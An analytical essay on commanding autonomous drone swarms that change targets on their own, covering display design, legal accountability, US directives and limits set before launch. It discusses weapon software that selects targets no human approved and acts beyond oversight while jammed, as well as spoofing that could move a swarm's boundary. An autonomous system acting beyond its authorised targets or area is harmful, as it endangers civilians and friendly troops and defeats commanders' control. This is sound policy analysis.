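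*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tests a small part of this difficulty in the laboratory. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm had grown or shrunk by two drones since the previous clip. Compared with clips where the size had stayed the same, accuracy was lower when the swarm had grown by eight and higher when it had shrunk by eight.

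Participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting, although they rated their surprise at only about 2.3 out of 5. The results suggest that people are worse at spotting a change in one drone just after the whole scene has become busier, such as when a second swarm arrives on the display. However, these are trends without significance tests, and participants did not have to take control of anything.

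Explanations might help supervisors catch up faster. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that machines tell their human partners why they chose a course of action and leave out irrelevant detail. Supervisors in the two laboratory studies received no explanations or summaries, so neither study can show whether this would work. An explanation could also do harm if the swarm has misidentified the target. A supervisor who reads "Rocket launcher found, higher priority than truck" could be persuaded to accept an attack on a farm trailer loaded with pipes.

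### Showing each drone or the whole group

Designers disagree about how much of a swarm to put on the screen. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) lists displays that earlier researchers compared. One showed the position and heading of every vehicle, one drew an ellipse around the group, and others showed only selected leaders. Hunt and colleagues write that group displays can reduce workload by hiding detail, but operators often still need to see individual vehicles, for example to find a fault.

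A display that shows the swarm as a group can hide a change of target by a few drones. If three of the twelve drones fly to a column six kilometres to the south, the centre of the group moves only 1.5 kilometres, to a spot where there may be no drones at all. An ellipse drawn around the group would stretch, but an officer could mistake that for a wider search. If the display shows only leaders and none of the three is a leader, nothing on it changes.

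A display that shows every drone can show more than an officer is able to use. In the invented swarm of 24 drones, each drone changes target once every five minutes, so there is a change every 12.5 seconds on average. If an officer needs 20 seconds to work out what each change means, every minute of flight creates 96 seconds of work. The officer falls behind even with a perfect link, and falls further behind once the drones reach an area full of targets.

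An officer who sees only a drone's position and heading also has to guess its target. The officer could watch the drone's whole approach without noticing that it had switched from one truck to another in the same column.

Grouping drones by what they are doing seems more useful than grouping them by where they are. The interface that Adams and colleagues studied gave vehicles on the same task a shared colour and a single handle, and let the commander pick out individual vehicles when necessary. If drones were grouped by target instead of task, the defection would appear as a new group of three heading south, which is much easier to notice than three altered headings. The researchers did not compare this design with the alternatives, and it depends on the drones reporting their new target. Without up-to-date reports, a display can go out of date. Krishnan and Ting (2026) admit in *Drone-Megaddon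 2026* that their 2014 app could not detect a crashed drone and left its icon at the last reported position indefinitely.

### From trials to a headquarters in combat

No one in these experiments supervised a lethal swarm. At Fort Campbell, printed tags represented enemies and explosives, and Bluetooth signals represented weapons. Cameras could read the tags easily, so operators seldom had to wonder whether the software had misidentified something. Adams and colleagues expect that a real recognition system would make more errors, which could add to the commander's workload.

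The participants were also unusually experienced or inexperienced. The OFFSET commanders had worked on their system for four years and probably did better than newly trained soldiers would. The people in the two laboratory studies had only a short introduction and might have improved with proper training.

Pressure is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. One OFFSET commander reported the maximum stress level fifteen minutes before a shift because of an audience of distinguished visitors. While the visitors watched, 16 per cent of workload estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent after they left. The team was also launching as many vehicles as it could during the visit, so stress was not the only cause. If visitors and a faster pace can increase an expert's workload this much, the overall overload figure of 3 per cent is a poor forecast for combat.

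Front-line units may also use far lower ratios than these. Krishnan and Ting, relying on other accounts of the wars in Ukraine and Israel, write that small units in sustained operations typically assign one operator to each drone. Their paper is a design proposal and weak evidence about tactics, but it is a reason not to treat 174 vehicles per operator as normal.

The lesson about self-ratings probably applies best to the operations officer, because people in any job are poor judges of what they have failed to notice. The workload figures are the least applicable because they describe people whose only job was the swarm. The operations officer also has aircraft, artillery and patrols to follow, and may glance at the drones once every few minutes. The nearest equivalent at Fort Campbell was Northrop Grumman's swarm commander, who watched the display and directed the mission but did not control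 the vehicles, and nobody measured what that person knew.

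## What a commander needs to know

Nobody can judge whether the swarm commander at Fort Campbell knew enough without first deciding how much a commander needs to know. An operator has to know where the drones are in order to steer them. A commander can leave most of that to the operator, but has to answer for whatever the drones destroy. The argument that retargeting swarms threaten command starts from this duty:

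1. Commanders answer for the force they order.
2. To answer for it, they must be able to foresee it, correct it or stop it.
3. To do that, they need a reasonably current picture.
4. A swarm that changes its own targets makes the picture stale.
5. Such a swarm therefore weakens command.

No official document appears to set out the whole argument, although officials often assert parts of it. The third step conflicts with how armies have always worked, even though every step sounds plausible.

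### Answering for a target nobody chose

In the invented case, the commander ordered an attack on the northern column and the drones chose the southern one. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the commander never ordered the attack on the southern column. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American legal website Just Security, describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the swarm might search for them one by one. If its attack then breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

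According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said in June 2026 that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a commander can answer for force professionally without being guilty of a crime. After the Gettysburg shooting, an admiral who had fired nothing accepted that he had failed to assess the risk building in the strike group. A commander who launches a swarm knowing that it may switch targets has accepted a risk in much the same way, and superiors can fairly ask why. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of what the accused knew or intended, which would be hard to find if software mistook a trailer for a rocket launcher. The law of command responsibility also fits such a case poorly, since it makes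 commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and software cannot commit a crime. The first premise is sound if "answer for" means giving an account to superiors, which is all the rest of the argument requires.

### A shell, a patrol and a swarm

People are sometimes held responsible for things they could not control. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Part of his defence was that American attacks had wrecked his communications. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand in 1946. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and had then charged him with lacking it.

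So the second premise doesn't always describe what courts do, but it is more convincing as a claim about what makes accountability useful. Punishing commanders for events they could not affect gives the next commander no reason to act differently, except perhaps by refusing to use the weapon.

The premise also requires only one of the three abilities. Gunners cannot correct or stop an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, but they can foresee roughly where it will land. A foot patrol is harder to predict, but its commander can usually call it back by radio. A swarm that picks its own targets under heavy jamming is less predictable than the shell, and its commander cannot call it back. Armies have long used weapons that are hard to predict or impossible to call back, but the combination is a new problem for command.

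### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to stop certain attacks if they can. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the International Committee of the Red Cross considers a duty to do everything feasible to cancel such attacks binding on every state under customary law.

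This duty would apply if the drones turned towards the farm trailer and an officer at headquarters saw from their video that it was carrying pipes. The officer would then have to try to stop the drones. A switch to another enemy column doesn't trigger the duty by itself, because enemy vehicles are normally lawful targets. The duty also doesn't protect the friendly patrol, whose safety depends on the army's own rules.

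If jamming blocks the video, nothing becomes apparent to the officer, and a cancellation order could not get through anyway. On a narrow reading, nobody has broken the duty to cancel, but headquarters then benefits from using weapons that keep it ignorant. On a better reading, compliance depends on the decisions made at launch, when the commander could still choose a different weapon or restrict this one.

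If a swarm may attack things no person has seen, its commander has to verify how its software recognises targets and what else is in the area, as well as the target on the order. A commander who verifies only the northern column learns nothing about the trailer. Defenders of swarms can point out that shells are lawful even though nobody can cancel one in flight, but gunners check the place the shell will hit.

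Software could also break off an attack when it detects an ambulance or a crowd. That would be a useful precaution, but it would depend on the same cameras and classifiers that caused the mistake.

### Commanding people out of sight

The Pentagon's public position supports the third premise. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, quotes an official as saying that the department's AI keeps commanders in charge by letting them act on "the most current and accurate operational picture possible".

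For most of history, commanders had no common operating picture. An admiral who sent a frigate over the horizon might wait months for news of it. A submarine captain or an infantry platoon behind a ridge may still have to act out of contact, and nobody thinks command has failed when they do. Armies handle this through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. The commander can judge what they will probably do from their training, habits and orders, without seeing what they are doing at every moment. If that is enough to command a platoon, a commander might be able to rely on the same kind of judgment with a swarm.

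The idea of commanding swarms this way is at least a decade old. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at a Washington think tank, cites the American paratroopers scattered across Normandy on D-Day. The bad drop wrecked their detailed plan, but the Germans found small groups all around them very hard to counter. Scharre argues that a swarm acting on a commander's intent could have the same advantage, with no central controller for the enemy to disable or hijack.

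He describes four ways to organise a swarm, and what headquarters can rely on depends on which one is used. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which drone B leaves its truck to attack a rocket launcher. The entries about what headquarters can know are inferences from the models.

| Scharre's model | How B gets its new target | Where the change is recorded | What headquarters can rely on if its link fails |
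|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | A central planner orders B to switch | With the planner | The last order, if drones may not switch without one |
| Hierarchical control | A "squad" controller orders B to switch | With that controller | Reports from any squad controller still in contact |
| Coordination by consensus | The drones vote or bid, and B wins | On the drones that received the result | The bidding rules, but not the bids |
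| Emergent coordination | B reacts to what it sees other drones do | Perhaps only on B | How the swarm behaved in tests |

Swarms lower in the table are generally harder to jam, and their behaviour is harder to foresee. Scharre accepts that the specific actions of a fully decentralised swarm would not necessarily be predictable. He also suggests that a swarm could use one model for some decisions and another for the rest. For example, drones might agree among themselves on how to search a valley, while a person approves each use of force. Mission command for swarms therefore doesn't have to include letting them choose targets.

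In one respect, commanders could know a swarm better than they know a platoon. Nobody can send the same lieutenant on the same mission 3,000 times to see how often he makes a bad decision, but engineers can do this with software, at least in simulation. It takes many trials to learn much about rare mistakes, however. Suppose a swarm flies 300 realistic test missions and never attacks a wrong target. If the true chance of a wrong attack on each mission is p, and the missions are independent, the chance of this clean record is:

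(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a swarm makes a wrong attack in 1 per cent of missions, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of flying 300 missions without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 clean missions therefore rule out only error rates above roughly one in 100. An army flying 100 missions a month could still expect a wrong attack every month. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean missions. These limits hold only if combat resembles the tests, and an enemy with decoys will try to make it different.

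### What a lieutenant brings to an order

The case for mission command depends on subordinates being able to fill in what an order leaves out. Suppose the commander wants to stop a column of trucks in the north because it is heading for a bridge that the brigade needs tonight. A lieutenant who knows about the bridge would probably ignore a more valuable column of launchers in the south, or report it and carry on. Drones that rank launchers above trucks would turn south unless a planner had loaded a rule about the bridge. The American bombs that chose targets together in 2020 used this kind of ranking, which planners had set beforehand.

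People also notice when an order leads somewhere absurd. Scharre's example of simple guidance for paratroopers is "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Taken literally, the order includes French farmers, but it is usable because any sane soldier knows not to shoot them. Software that applied it literally would shoot the farmers, and whoever wrote the instruction might not see the problem until afterwards.

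Commanders can also question a human subordinate. This matters most before the mission, because radio jamming can cut off a lieutenant as completely as a drone. Armies commonly have subordinates explain an order back to the person who gave it. A commander can ask, "What will you do if you find a second column?", and discover a misunderstanding while there is time to correct it. The nearest equivalent for a swarm would be to simulate the mission before launch with a second column added and see where the drones go. Even a short simulation like this would have been very useful in the invented case.

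People can still be unreliable when they are out of contact. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he did not believe the Second World War had ended. He gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him of his orders. Even with working radios, the Gettysburg's crew failed to challenge a captain who was making a mistake. Machines may also improve. A swarm that could explain its likely choices before launch would narrow the gap described here between trained people and software that follows a target ranking.

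But a fault in the recognition software can cause every swarm that uses it to make the same mistake on the same day, however capable each swarm is, whereas a lieutenant who misunderstands an order leads only one platoon astray.

The third premise is therefore too strong. An operations officer who knows that the swarm may attack anything within a certain area can keep the patrol out of it without live data, but then neither the patrol nor anyone else can use that ground. Commanders need either a current picture or both reliable knowledge of what the swarm might do on its own and enough room to plan for the worst case.

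Besides knowing what the swarm is doing, a commander needs to know what has changed elsewhere. An order that was right at 14:00 may be wrong at 14:10 because refugees have started down the southern road or a ceasefire has begun. The drones would still be following the 14:00 order, so their information about what the commander wants would be out of date too. This problem is much worse with drones that can wait over an area for hours than with drones whose batteries last only twenty minutes.

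David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, published *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it* with Isaac Flanagan in Foreign Affairs in March 2026. They assume that warfare is moving towards autonomy anyway, and observe that electronic warfare is already cutting links between operators and machines. They expect units of machines as large as a battalion to coordinate without human intervention. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* quotes them describing autonomy as a "command-design problem" that needs new doctrine and new organisations.

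If they are right about the links, a headquarters that insists on a current picture may have to keep its drones on the ground. That is a good reason to work out what else could support a commander's decision, though the alternatives may still not be good enough, particularly for attacks near civilians or friendly troops.

### How far retargeting is to blame

Jamming is much of the reason the picture goes stale, though the fourth premise attributes this to retargeting. In the invented case, the display goes wrong only because both the drones can switch targets and jamming delays their report.

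The common operating picture can also be wrong when people make every decision, because information about a target can be out of date. In the early days of the Iran war, American forces struck a girls' school that old data reportedly still labelled as a military facility, according to NOTUS. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed in what appears to be the same attack, on a school beside a naval base at Minab.

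Retargeting can also leave headquarters knowing more. The twelve drones found a southern column that nobody at headquarters had noticed. Once their report got through, the display would be better than before they launched. A swarm that could attack only its assigned target might have flown past the column without recording it.

Retargeting adds a new way for the picture to become wrong quickly, even when nobody at headquarters has done anything. The building at Minab presumably changed its use long before the attack, which left time for somebody to check, whereas the drones changed their target four minutes before the officer looked. A more accurate fourth premise would be that retargeting makes the displayed targets unreliable whenever reports arrive more slowly than the drones can switch.

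A commander may get more of what he wants from a swarm that can adapt. If the northern column had dispersed before the drones arrived, a swarm that kept to its original target would have attacked an empty road. But a successful strike in the south can still kill the patrol or draw the reserve company to the wrong place. Retargeting weakens a commander's control over the individual attack, but it weakens his command of the wider battle mainly when his staff have planned as though the original target were certain.

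### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select their own targets, nor does it require a person to approve each target. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 revision kept the "appropriate levels" phrase unchanged. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

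The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS also said that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. The directive's text is less strict. It describes autonomous weapon systems as those that can pick and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and it sets out how to get one approved.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on whether an operator has selected the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. If a person approves five vehicles and three drones pick among them, the drones are probably semi-autonomous, since the Department of Defense lets such weapons prioritise selected targets. If the drones are allowed to attack a column that nobody has seen, they are autonomous. They normally need approval from three senior officials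 before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

Another provision, closer to the problem of the southern road, requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. The area requirement was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area. He also points out that testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, whereas the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" it.

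Under jamming, the drones cannot request input, so a swarm about to leave its area would have to stop. But if both roads lie inside the area, the drones could turn south without breaking either limit. Whether they have followed the order then depends on how the commander worded it. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An attack on the southern column is unintended if the order was to destroy the northern column, but not if it was to destroy enemy vehicles in the valley. If the staff writes the second order but displays the first, it puts the operating picture out of step with the order.

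The directive also requires interfaces to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". This feedback might tell the drone operator about the turn south, but the officer releasing the patrol works from a different screen. The directive sets no maximum age for the feedback and has no provision for passing it to other headquarters. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero.

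### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though an unpublished revision may exist. NDTV reports that the Pentagon rewrote its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and that under the new text AI would start actions while humans monitor them. A stale picture would be more serious under that arrangement, because monitoring would be most of the human's remaining role.

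The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable", among other things. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Mission command offers steerability but lacks controllability. A jammed swarm could still be steerable, because planners shaped its behaviour before launch, but nobody at headquarters could monitor or correct it.

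It is less clear that such a swarm would violate the memorandum. The memorandum requires systems to be "designed to be" controllable, and a supplier could claim this for a swarm that responds perfectly over a working link. It does not state how long a loss of control may last. The revised directive could settle this, and a limit in minutes would be more useful to commanders than another general term like "controllable".

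The relevant clause of the memorandum makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention what a weapon hits, so the first premise has to rest on military practice and the law of war. CSIS reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability at every level of command, and the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* similarly describes accountability for AI as resting with the military chain of command.

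Opinions differ on how much the revision will change. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might deliberately trigger such incidents to make host countries restrict American bases. Two former Pentagon officials, Jack Shanahan and Michael Horowitz, told Breaking Defense that they saw mostly continuity in the memorandum. Its demands for testing and control fit their view, while the short deadline and the instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment fit Gallego's concern. Neither view can be confirmed without the revised text.

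Existing practice gives some reason for concern. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and monitoring a product over its lifetime differs from monitoring one mission. Still, an official with no plan for lifetime monitoring is unlikely to have worked out how to monitor a mission, which is harder.

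### Two proposals for the definitions

A Just Security article recommends that the Pentagon keep its definitions and clarify them, starting with "specific target group". The article suggests that the examples in the directive, such as a particular formation of tanks, may exclude broad categories like "any armored vehicle". The glossary explicitly excludes any general class or type of target. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision.

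The case of the scattered tanks remains unresolved because the glossary does not define when a group stops being a group. A clear rule would help staff as well as lawyers. If permission ended when the formation broke up, a headquarters that had lost contact could at least assume that the drones would not chase individual tanks into the next valley. This would work only if the drones could detect the break-up, and two formations crossing on a road could cause errors.

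CSIS proposes a much larger change, which would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs weapons from elsewhere. The current directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a company might argue that its orchestration software needs no review even if that software picks every target. The CSIS definition would close this loophole, but it would also cover "any agent" in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could be taken to include a program that only schedules reconnaissance flights. Reviewers would need a narrower test, such as whether the software can assign a weapon to a target that no person has approved.

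The two proposals deal with different failures. When orchestration software at headquarters changes a target, its server records the change at once, but the commander may not notice. When jammed drones change targets, headquarters may have no record of it. The CSIS definition would bring more orchestration systems under review, and a stricter rule on target groups would limit the changes jammed drones can make. With either proposal in place, a commander could still not know, four minutes into a flight, which road the drones are heading for.

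What a commander needs to know depends largely on doctrine and training. Hvylya's *Autonomous Trinkets* quotes Petraeus and Flanagan's complaint that the Pentagon buys drones without adequately considering how to command coordinated groups of them. The Pentagon is now creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces that can adapt in combat while "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement does not mention what commanders should know about those forces after launch.

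## Limits set before launch

A commander who cannot find out which target a swarm has chosen may still know which targets it was allowed to choose. Before launch, planners can program the drones with control measures, which are boundaries, time windows or rules that limit where, when or against what the drones may use force. If the drones may attack only on the northern road, the officer with the outdated display can let the patrol take the southern one without knowing what the drones are doing. This works only if the drones stay within their limits, and even then each limit leaves something unknown.

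### Sixty-four square kilometres or four

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and has been silent for three minutes. It can have covered at most 25 × 180 = 4,500 metres, so it is somewhere within 4.5 kilometres of its last reported position. The area of that circle is:

π × 4.5² ≈ 64 square kilometres

If the drone was inside a square of 2 by 2 kilometres when it last reported, and its software keeps it there, the area the patrol has to avoid drops to 4 square kilometres, a sixteenth of what it would be without that limit.

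The boundary helps more the longer a drone is silent. After six minutes, the circle the drone could have reached has grown to about 254 square kilometres, while the square is still 4. The boundary adds nothing at first, because a drone in the middle of the square needs 40 seconds to reach the nearest edge, and until then the circle lies entirely inside the square. After 57 seconds the drone could be anywhere in the square, and headquarters' uncertainty about its position stops growing.

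A steady wind of 10 metres per second shifts the circle 1.8 kilometres downwind in three minutes. An officer who centres the circle on the last report would treat as safe some ground that the drone can reach. The square stays in place, provided the drone has enough power to fly against the wind.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes a US Navy anti-ship Tomahawk missile from the 1980s that used the same geometry to look for enemy ships. If the missile found nothing where the ship should have been, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. When a swarm is silent, a headquarters has to do this calculation to work out where its own weapons could be.

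### What the boundary does not fix

People, including friendly troops, can enter the square after launch. Suppose the drones have twenty minutes of power and a road through the square carries three cars an hour. On average, one car will drive in before the batteries run out. If cars arrive independently, the chance that no car enters in that time is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. A patrol retreating on foot at 5 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 12 minutes, so a check that found no friendly troops within a kilometre of the boundary is reliable for at most 12 minutes.

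A drone's calculated position may also be wrong, and jamming can increase the error. Because the software uses this position to enforce the boundary, an error of 200 metres could let a drone fly almost 200 metres outside the square while the software places it just inside. Planners can keep friendly troops another 200 metres back or program a smaller square. Moving each edge in by 200 metres shrinks the square from 4 to 2.56 square kilometres (1.6 × 1.6), so the drones lose 36 per cent of their permitted area.

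Errors like this tend to grow in flight. If a drone without satellite navigation drifts by 2 per cent of the distance it flies, it is 90 metres off after three minutes and 600 metres off after twenty. A margin of 600 metres on each side would shrink the square to 0.64 square kilometres, which is hardly worth searching with a swarm. Deliberate deception is harder to allow for. An enemy who feeds the drones false satellite signals could in effect move the square on to the southern road, and the drones' records would still show them inside it.

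Planners also have to decide what the boundary applies to. If a truck drives out of the square while a drone is diving at it, the drone can follow the truck across the boundary or give up the attack. A rule that covers only the drone's position at the start of its dive would allow an explosion outside the square.

### Time, targets and the number of attacks

A time window lets the staff work out when the ground becomes safe again. If the drones may attack only between 14:00 and 14:20, the patrol can set off shortly after 14:20, allowing for clock errors and any dive already under way, even if nobody has heard from the drones. The window also limits how long an outdated order can do harm if refugees appear or a ceasefire begins. During the twenty minutes, however, the staff know no more than they did before, and afterwards a crashed drone with a live warhead may still be lying on the road.

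Limits on target classes narrow what the drones look for. According to Work, American weapons that select their own targets compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only what matches. If the library contains only rocket launchers, a patrol in ordinary trucks is in less danger. The software can still mistake a farm trailer for a launcher, and a vehicle's type does not show which side is using it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed tanks.

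An enemy who recovers a drone may also learn its target list and build decoys to match. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone was readable.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from one mistaken rule, but a swarm can keep to the cap only if its drones share a count of the attacks made. Suppose twelve drones are allowed three attacks in total, and jamming splits them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each group could then make three attacks, for a total of six. Planners can prevent this by arming only three drones, each for a single attack, and using the rest as scouts. But if the enemy has a one-in-four chance of shooting down each armed drone before it attacks, the commander gets only 2.25 attacks on average.

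Commanders can exclude protected places, such as hospitals, from the square. A circle with a radius of 500 metres around a clinic removes about 0.8 square kilometres, a fifth of the total. As long as the drones' navigation is accurate, this stops them from choosing any target inside the circle. It doesn't protect a clinic that moved into a barn yesterday and isn't on anyone's list, and the strike on the school at Minab showed how out of date such lists can be.

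Separation from friendly forces restricts the people instead of the drones. Work's example is CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them, so nobody needed to know which submarine a mine would attack. On land, the method depends on every friendly unit having the boundary on its map, including allies whose less secret network may not show it.

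Planning software already includes some of these limits. The U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* describes a platoon leader entering the commander's guidance on target types, engagement areas, ammunition use and battery life, which the software used to match weapons to threats. This guidance is useful, but it differs from a limit that the drone itself enforces in flight.

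### What the drones do when the link fails

Drones also need a rule for what to do when they lose contact. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish software company Scaleout, lists four actions that planners can approve in advance: continue a bounded task, return, hold or land. In *Achtung-Swarm!*, Bolen (2025), a US Army major who envisions formations of about a thousand drones, proposes a more aggressive rule, under which jammed drones would either follow their algorithms or make a final attack. The assumptions and risks in the table are inferences from these rules.

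| Rule when the link fails | What headquarters can assume | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The drones may attack any permitted target in the area until the window closes | The displayed targets go out of date |
| Return | The attack is over and the drones are flying back | The enemy can end any attack by jamming it |
| Hold | The drones are circling near a known point | Their batteries run down, and somebody must decide what happens next |
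| Land | The drones are on the ground and not attacking | Civilians or enemy troops find live warheads |
| Attack at once | The danger will be over soon | The enemy's jammer determines when the drones attack |

Whichever rule they choose, the staff need to know when it takes effect. If a drone waits 60 seconds before it treats the link as lost, it can still pick a new target at 59 seconds. If one message gets through the jamming every 50 seconds, the timer keeps restarting and the drone never turns back.

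A link can also fail in one direction, so that the drones still receive messages from headquarters but their own reports no longer arrive. The officer may then assume that the drones have gone home, as their rule for a lost link requires. But because messages are still reaching the drones, their software treats the link as working and they carry on attacking.

A technique from computer networking called a lease would deal with this. Headquarters would send the drones permission to attack that expires after, say, 60 seconds, and keep renewing it for as long as the attack should continue. To clear the southern road, the officer would stop renewing the permission and wait for it to expire, plus a margin for clock errors and dives in progress. The drones would not need to reply. The drawback is that an enemy could disarm the swarm by jamming the renewals.

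### The Swedish strike

In September 2026, Amir reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and struck it. The flight had taken place several months earlier at the Winter Demo 2026 of BAE Systems Bofors, an arms manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone ran Scaleout's software. After somebody pressed a button to start the mission, it searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the best target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

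People had set the parameters for attacking an engineering vehicle, so the drone had less choice than "picked its own target" suggests. A pilot also stood by to take over, which requires a link. Although the drone could finish the mission without one, the flight is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave out of contact.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software's maker, Scaleout, describes retargeting in more detail. It covers a test at Karlskoga in Sweden at −18°C. Tom's Hardware treats this test as separate from the public demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors, but Hellander gives the same temperature for the public demonstration, so they may well be the same event. The software scores every object it detects against criteria that planners can adjust. If a higher-scoring target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without an operator. If the drone loses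 sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

In that account, Scaleout mentions no boundary and no rule for breaking off a pursuit at the edge of an area. Scaleout's shorter description in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* refers only to "mission requirements". The claim that people drew the area comes from the headline of Amir's article, which mentions a human-drawn map. A map can guide a search without confining it, so it is unclear whether the drone would have pursued a better target a hundred metres outside the area.

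The test also shows why accurate aim isn't enough to keep a drone on the right side of a boundary. By averaging many camera images, the drone located its target to within one or two metres. But it calculates the target's position from its own, so if its estimate of its own position were 200 metres off, its estimate of the target's would be too. The drone could still hit the target, because it steers by camera in the final approach, but it would record the hit on the wrong side of the boundary.

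NATO does not appear to have published its own account of the strike. According to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), the alliance's DIANA accelerator programme selected Scaleout for a reconnaissance project in February 2025. The development funding was modest, at 100,000 euros according to Tom's Hardware.

An American test the same winter left the drones much less choice. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that a single operator in Florida assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the attacks. The drones then hit three targets at the same time. Under this arrangement, a headquarters knows every target in advance, but the drones can't adapt if a target turns out to be empty.

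### From fire-support lines to swarm zones

Armies have long used lines on maps to keep their fire away from their own troops. A no-fire area protects a particular place. Beyond a coordinated fire line, ground units may fire shells and rockets without further coordination. Air staffs reserve blocks of airspace in a similar way. Planners could draw a swarm's area with much the same symbols, but it would have to do more: allow the drones to attack inside it, stop them attacking outside it, and warn friendly troops to stay away. Another difference is that a gun crew firing under the existing measures knows what it is shooting at, while a swarm can change targets on its own.

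Bolen comes closest to adapting these measures for swarms. In his "reconnaissance strike zones", drones would attack without human involvement, and other friendly weapons could fire into a zone without clearance if it held only drones. One version is a hollow cylinder around ground that paratroopers have seized, with the troops in the hole. Its outer edge would be the fire support coordination line, a second line further from the troops. If no friendly troops belong in the zone, staff do not need to know which target each drone has chosen. In the earlier example of 24 drones, every target line on the display could be wrong without endangering a patrol outside the zone.

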